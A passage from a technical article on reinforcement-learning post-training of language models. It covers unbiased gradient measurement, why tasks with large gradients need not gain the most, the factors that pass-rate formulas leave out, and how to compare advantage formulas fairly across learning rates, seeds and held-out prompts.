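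The counts predict influence under the one-parameter model. Measuring the gradients tests the prediction, but the obvious measurement, the squared length of a band's average gradient, is too high because it includes noise. If g is the true gradient, ĝ the average over B independent samples and Σ the covariance matrix of a single sample, then

E[‖ĝ‖²] = ‖g‖² + trace(Σ)/B

Suppose two bands both have a true squared length of 1 and a trace of 1,000. The measured squared length averages 11 for a band with 100 samples in the batch and 41 for a band with 25, so the second band looks almost four times as influential only because it has fewer samples.

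Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, avoid this by splitting the samples into two halves and taking the inner product of the two average gradients. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so the result is correct on average, but individual values can be negative and have to be averaged over many steps. To save computation, they use only the gradient of the model's last attention block, after checking on one model that other blocks gave the same ranking of tasks. With group-relative advantages, all the rollouts in a group should go in the same half because they share a baseline.

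The same method can give each band a signed share of the update. The share is computed from the inner product of the band's contribution, measured on one half, with the whole batch's gradient, measured on the other. The shares add up to 100% on average, and a band has a negative share if its contribution points against the whole batch's gradient.

### A large gradient is not a large gain

Wu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and two mixtures of tasks. The first mixture contained competitive programming, Countdown puzzles, MATH problems and questions about financial reports. The second contained simple arithmetic, MATH and DeepScaleR, a harder mathematics collection. Every task was equally likely to supply a prompt, so differences in dataset size can't explain the results. Wu and colleagues defined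 a task's learning gain at a given step as its average training reward over a window after that step minus its average over an equal window before it.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of the other two mathematics tasks. Its reward rose early in training, but in the second half it rose less than theirs, even though its gradients were still the largest. In the mixed set, programming had squared gradients up to 15 times as large as those of MATH but one of the smallest gains in reward.

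The usual explanations don't account well for the differences in gradient size between tasks. Within a task, larger average absolute advantages went with larger gradients, but tasks with similar advantages had very different gradients. Neither average reward nor prompt length showed a consistent relation with gradient size across tasks. The financial questions had long prompts and large gradients, while arithmetic had the shortest prompts and the largest gradients. Wu and colleagues also found no clear relation with answer length. They argue that averaging over tokens should make length irrelevant, but this is less convincing because dividing by each answer's length gives each token in a short answer more weight.

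They then tested whether large gradients mark the tasks most worth practicing, by drawing tasks with larger gradients more often. The table shows average test accuracy:

| Model | Mixture | Equal sampling | More of the large-gradient tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Four domains | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four domains | 46.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 55.6% | 55.2% |
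| Qwen2.5-7B | Four domains | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 69.7% | 66.0% |

The average fell in five of six cases, but most of the differences are probably within the range of chance variation. In another Llama run, the sampling rule barely differed from equal sampling, yet the average was still 43.7% instead of 46.6%. The experiment gives no reason to favor large-gradient tasks and only weak evidence that doing so is harmful.

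Curvature may explain why a task can have a large gradient but little left to gain. Suppose a task's shortfall from its best possible reward is f = c·x²/2, where x is the distance from the best parameters and c is the curvature. The squared gradient is then c²x² = 2cf. If two tasks have the same shortfall but one has 33 times the curvature, its squared gradient is also 33 times as large. Wu and colleagues make a more general form of this argument, which also explains why gradients can track gains within a task but not between tasks. They leave open why the tasks differ so much.

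A developer should compare a task's gradient with its earlier values and check the task's gain on held-out prompts before changing the task's weight.

### What do the pass-rate formulas leave out?

Bay and Yearick say their analysis leaves out clipping, the KL penalty, stale rollouts and rewards other than 0 and 1. Optimizers, batch-level normalization and shared parameters also matter in real runs. Each of these can distort the forecast in a different way.

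If a run makes several updates on the same rollouts, the formulas overstate the influence of prompts with large advantages because they ignore clipping. With the common limit of 20%, a token that starts with a probability of 1% stops contributing to a positive update once its probability reaches 1.2%, which happens sooner when the advantage is large. Rare correct answers to hard prompts are the most likely to lose influence this way.

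A KL penalty gives groups whose advantages are all zero more influence on training than the formulas predict, because it still pulls the model toward the reference model on those prompts and can undo some earlier learning.

Stale rollouts make prompts look harder than they are while the model is improving. If an older copy of the model had a pass rate of 0.05 on a prompt and the current model has a pass rate of 0.2, a large MaxRL group of the older copy's answers still gives the prompt a weight of about 20 instead of 5, so a forecast from current pass rates understates the weight. If the model has got worse on the prompt, the forecast overstates it.

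Some recipes divide all advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. This doesn't change each group's share within a batch, but a mixed group counts for more when many other groups in the batch have only zero advantages. If the proportion of mixed groups falls to a quarter of its earlier value and those groups are otherwise similar, the standard deviation halves and each mixed group counts twice as much. The formulas therefore understate the influence of the last unsolved prompts late in a run.

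Adam rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. When gradients shrink overall, the actual steps therefore shrink much less, and noise can keep moving the model after most of the signal has gone. Even a step with no gradient changes the parameters a little, because Adam also carries over part of earlier updates. The rescaling favors prompts whose gradients fall on parameters that other prompts rarely use, so their share of the raw gradient understates their effect. Many runs also cap the length of the whole gradient, which reduces the influence of prompts that occasionally produce very large gradients, so their share of the raw gradient overstates their effect.

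Because prompts share parameters, the formulas can underestimate or overestimate how much the model improves on a given prompt. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) followed prompts whose groups were all wrong at an early checkpoint. Under GRPO, those groups contributed no gradient, yet the model gradually learned to solve some of the prompts, presumably through what it learned from others. Conversely, interference from other prompts can lower the pass rate of a prompt that supplies a large share of the update.

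Only an experiment can show how much a difficulty band contributes to the final model. One can leave a random half of the hard prompts out of training, then compare pass rates on the two halves. If both improve equally, the hard prompts' own updates probably had little direct effect on their pass rates. A more complete test is to train again without the whole band, replace its rollouts with the same number from other bands, and compare the two models on held-out prompts. This doubles the compute, so it is most practical on a small model.

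### Comparing advantage formulas fairly

A new formula usually changes the overall size of the updates as well as the balance between prompts. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Decugis and colleagues measured gradients 0.27 times as large with Power α = 2 as with mean-only GRPO, and 0.04 times as large with plain pass@8. They calculate that, to compensate for the differences in gradient size, pass@8 needs a learning rate about 27 times GRPO's and MaxRL needs about a third of GRPO's.

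The paper also describes a very different rule, which equalizes the learning rate times the largest advantage. The largest advantage is 1 under plain pass@8 and just below 1 under mean-only GRPO, so this rule would give the two almost the same learning rate. Researchers who compare methods at "equal scale" therefore need to state which quantity they equalized.

No single learning rate can keep two formulas' updates the same size throughout a run. In the one-parameter model with groups of eight, MaxRL's update is 2.4 times as large as GRPO's at a pass rate of 0.05 and 0.43 times as large at 0.95. One can either rescale every update to the same length, or try several learning rates for each formula and compare the best results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* shows how much the learning rate can affect a run. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy peaked at step 30 and then fell by ten points,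 while at 3 × 10⁻⁶ the model was still improving at step 80.

Both methods should also get the same number of rollouts, including the ones they discard. Dynamic sampling looks better plotted against updates than against generated answers or GPU-hours.

Results by difficulty band show where a gain came from, provided that each prompt stays in its original band. If the developer sorts prompts again at every checkpoint, those that improve leave the hard band, so the band never seems to get better. If the developer uses the same rollouts to sort prompts and to measure their starting pass rates, the hard band can seem to improve even without training. In the invented set, the prompts with no correct answer in eight tries have an average true pass rate of 2.4%, so a second measurement would show an improvement from zero.

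Several seeds are necessary because chance early in a run can have lasting effects. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, one seed's accuracy peaked at step 150 and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other's peaked at the last step. Geodesic, a research group, simulated RLOO on a toy problem with two equally good answers. Runs from the same starting point settled on different answers, and their results varied more with small batches and high learning rates. If final accuracy has a standard deviation of two points across seeds, each formula needs about eight runs before a two-point difference between formulas equals two standard errors.

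The final comparison should use held-out prompts from every band and a fixed rule for choosing the checkpoint. Training accuracy can favor a formula because the model has memorized the prompts that formula weights most. Choosing each run's best checkpoint by its test accuracy favors the formula whose accuracy fluctuates most.
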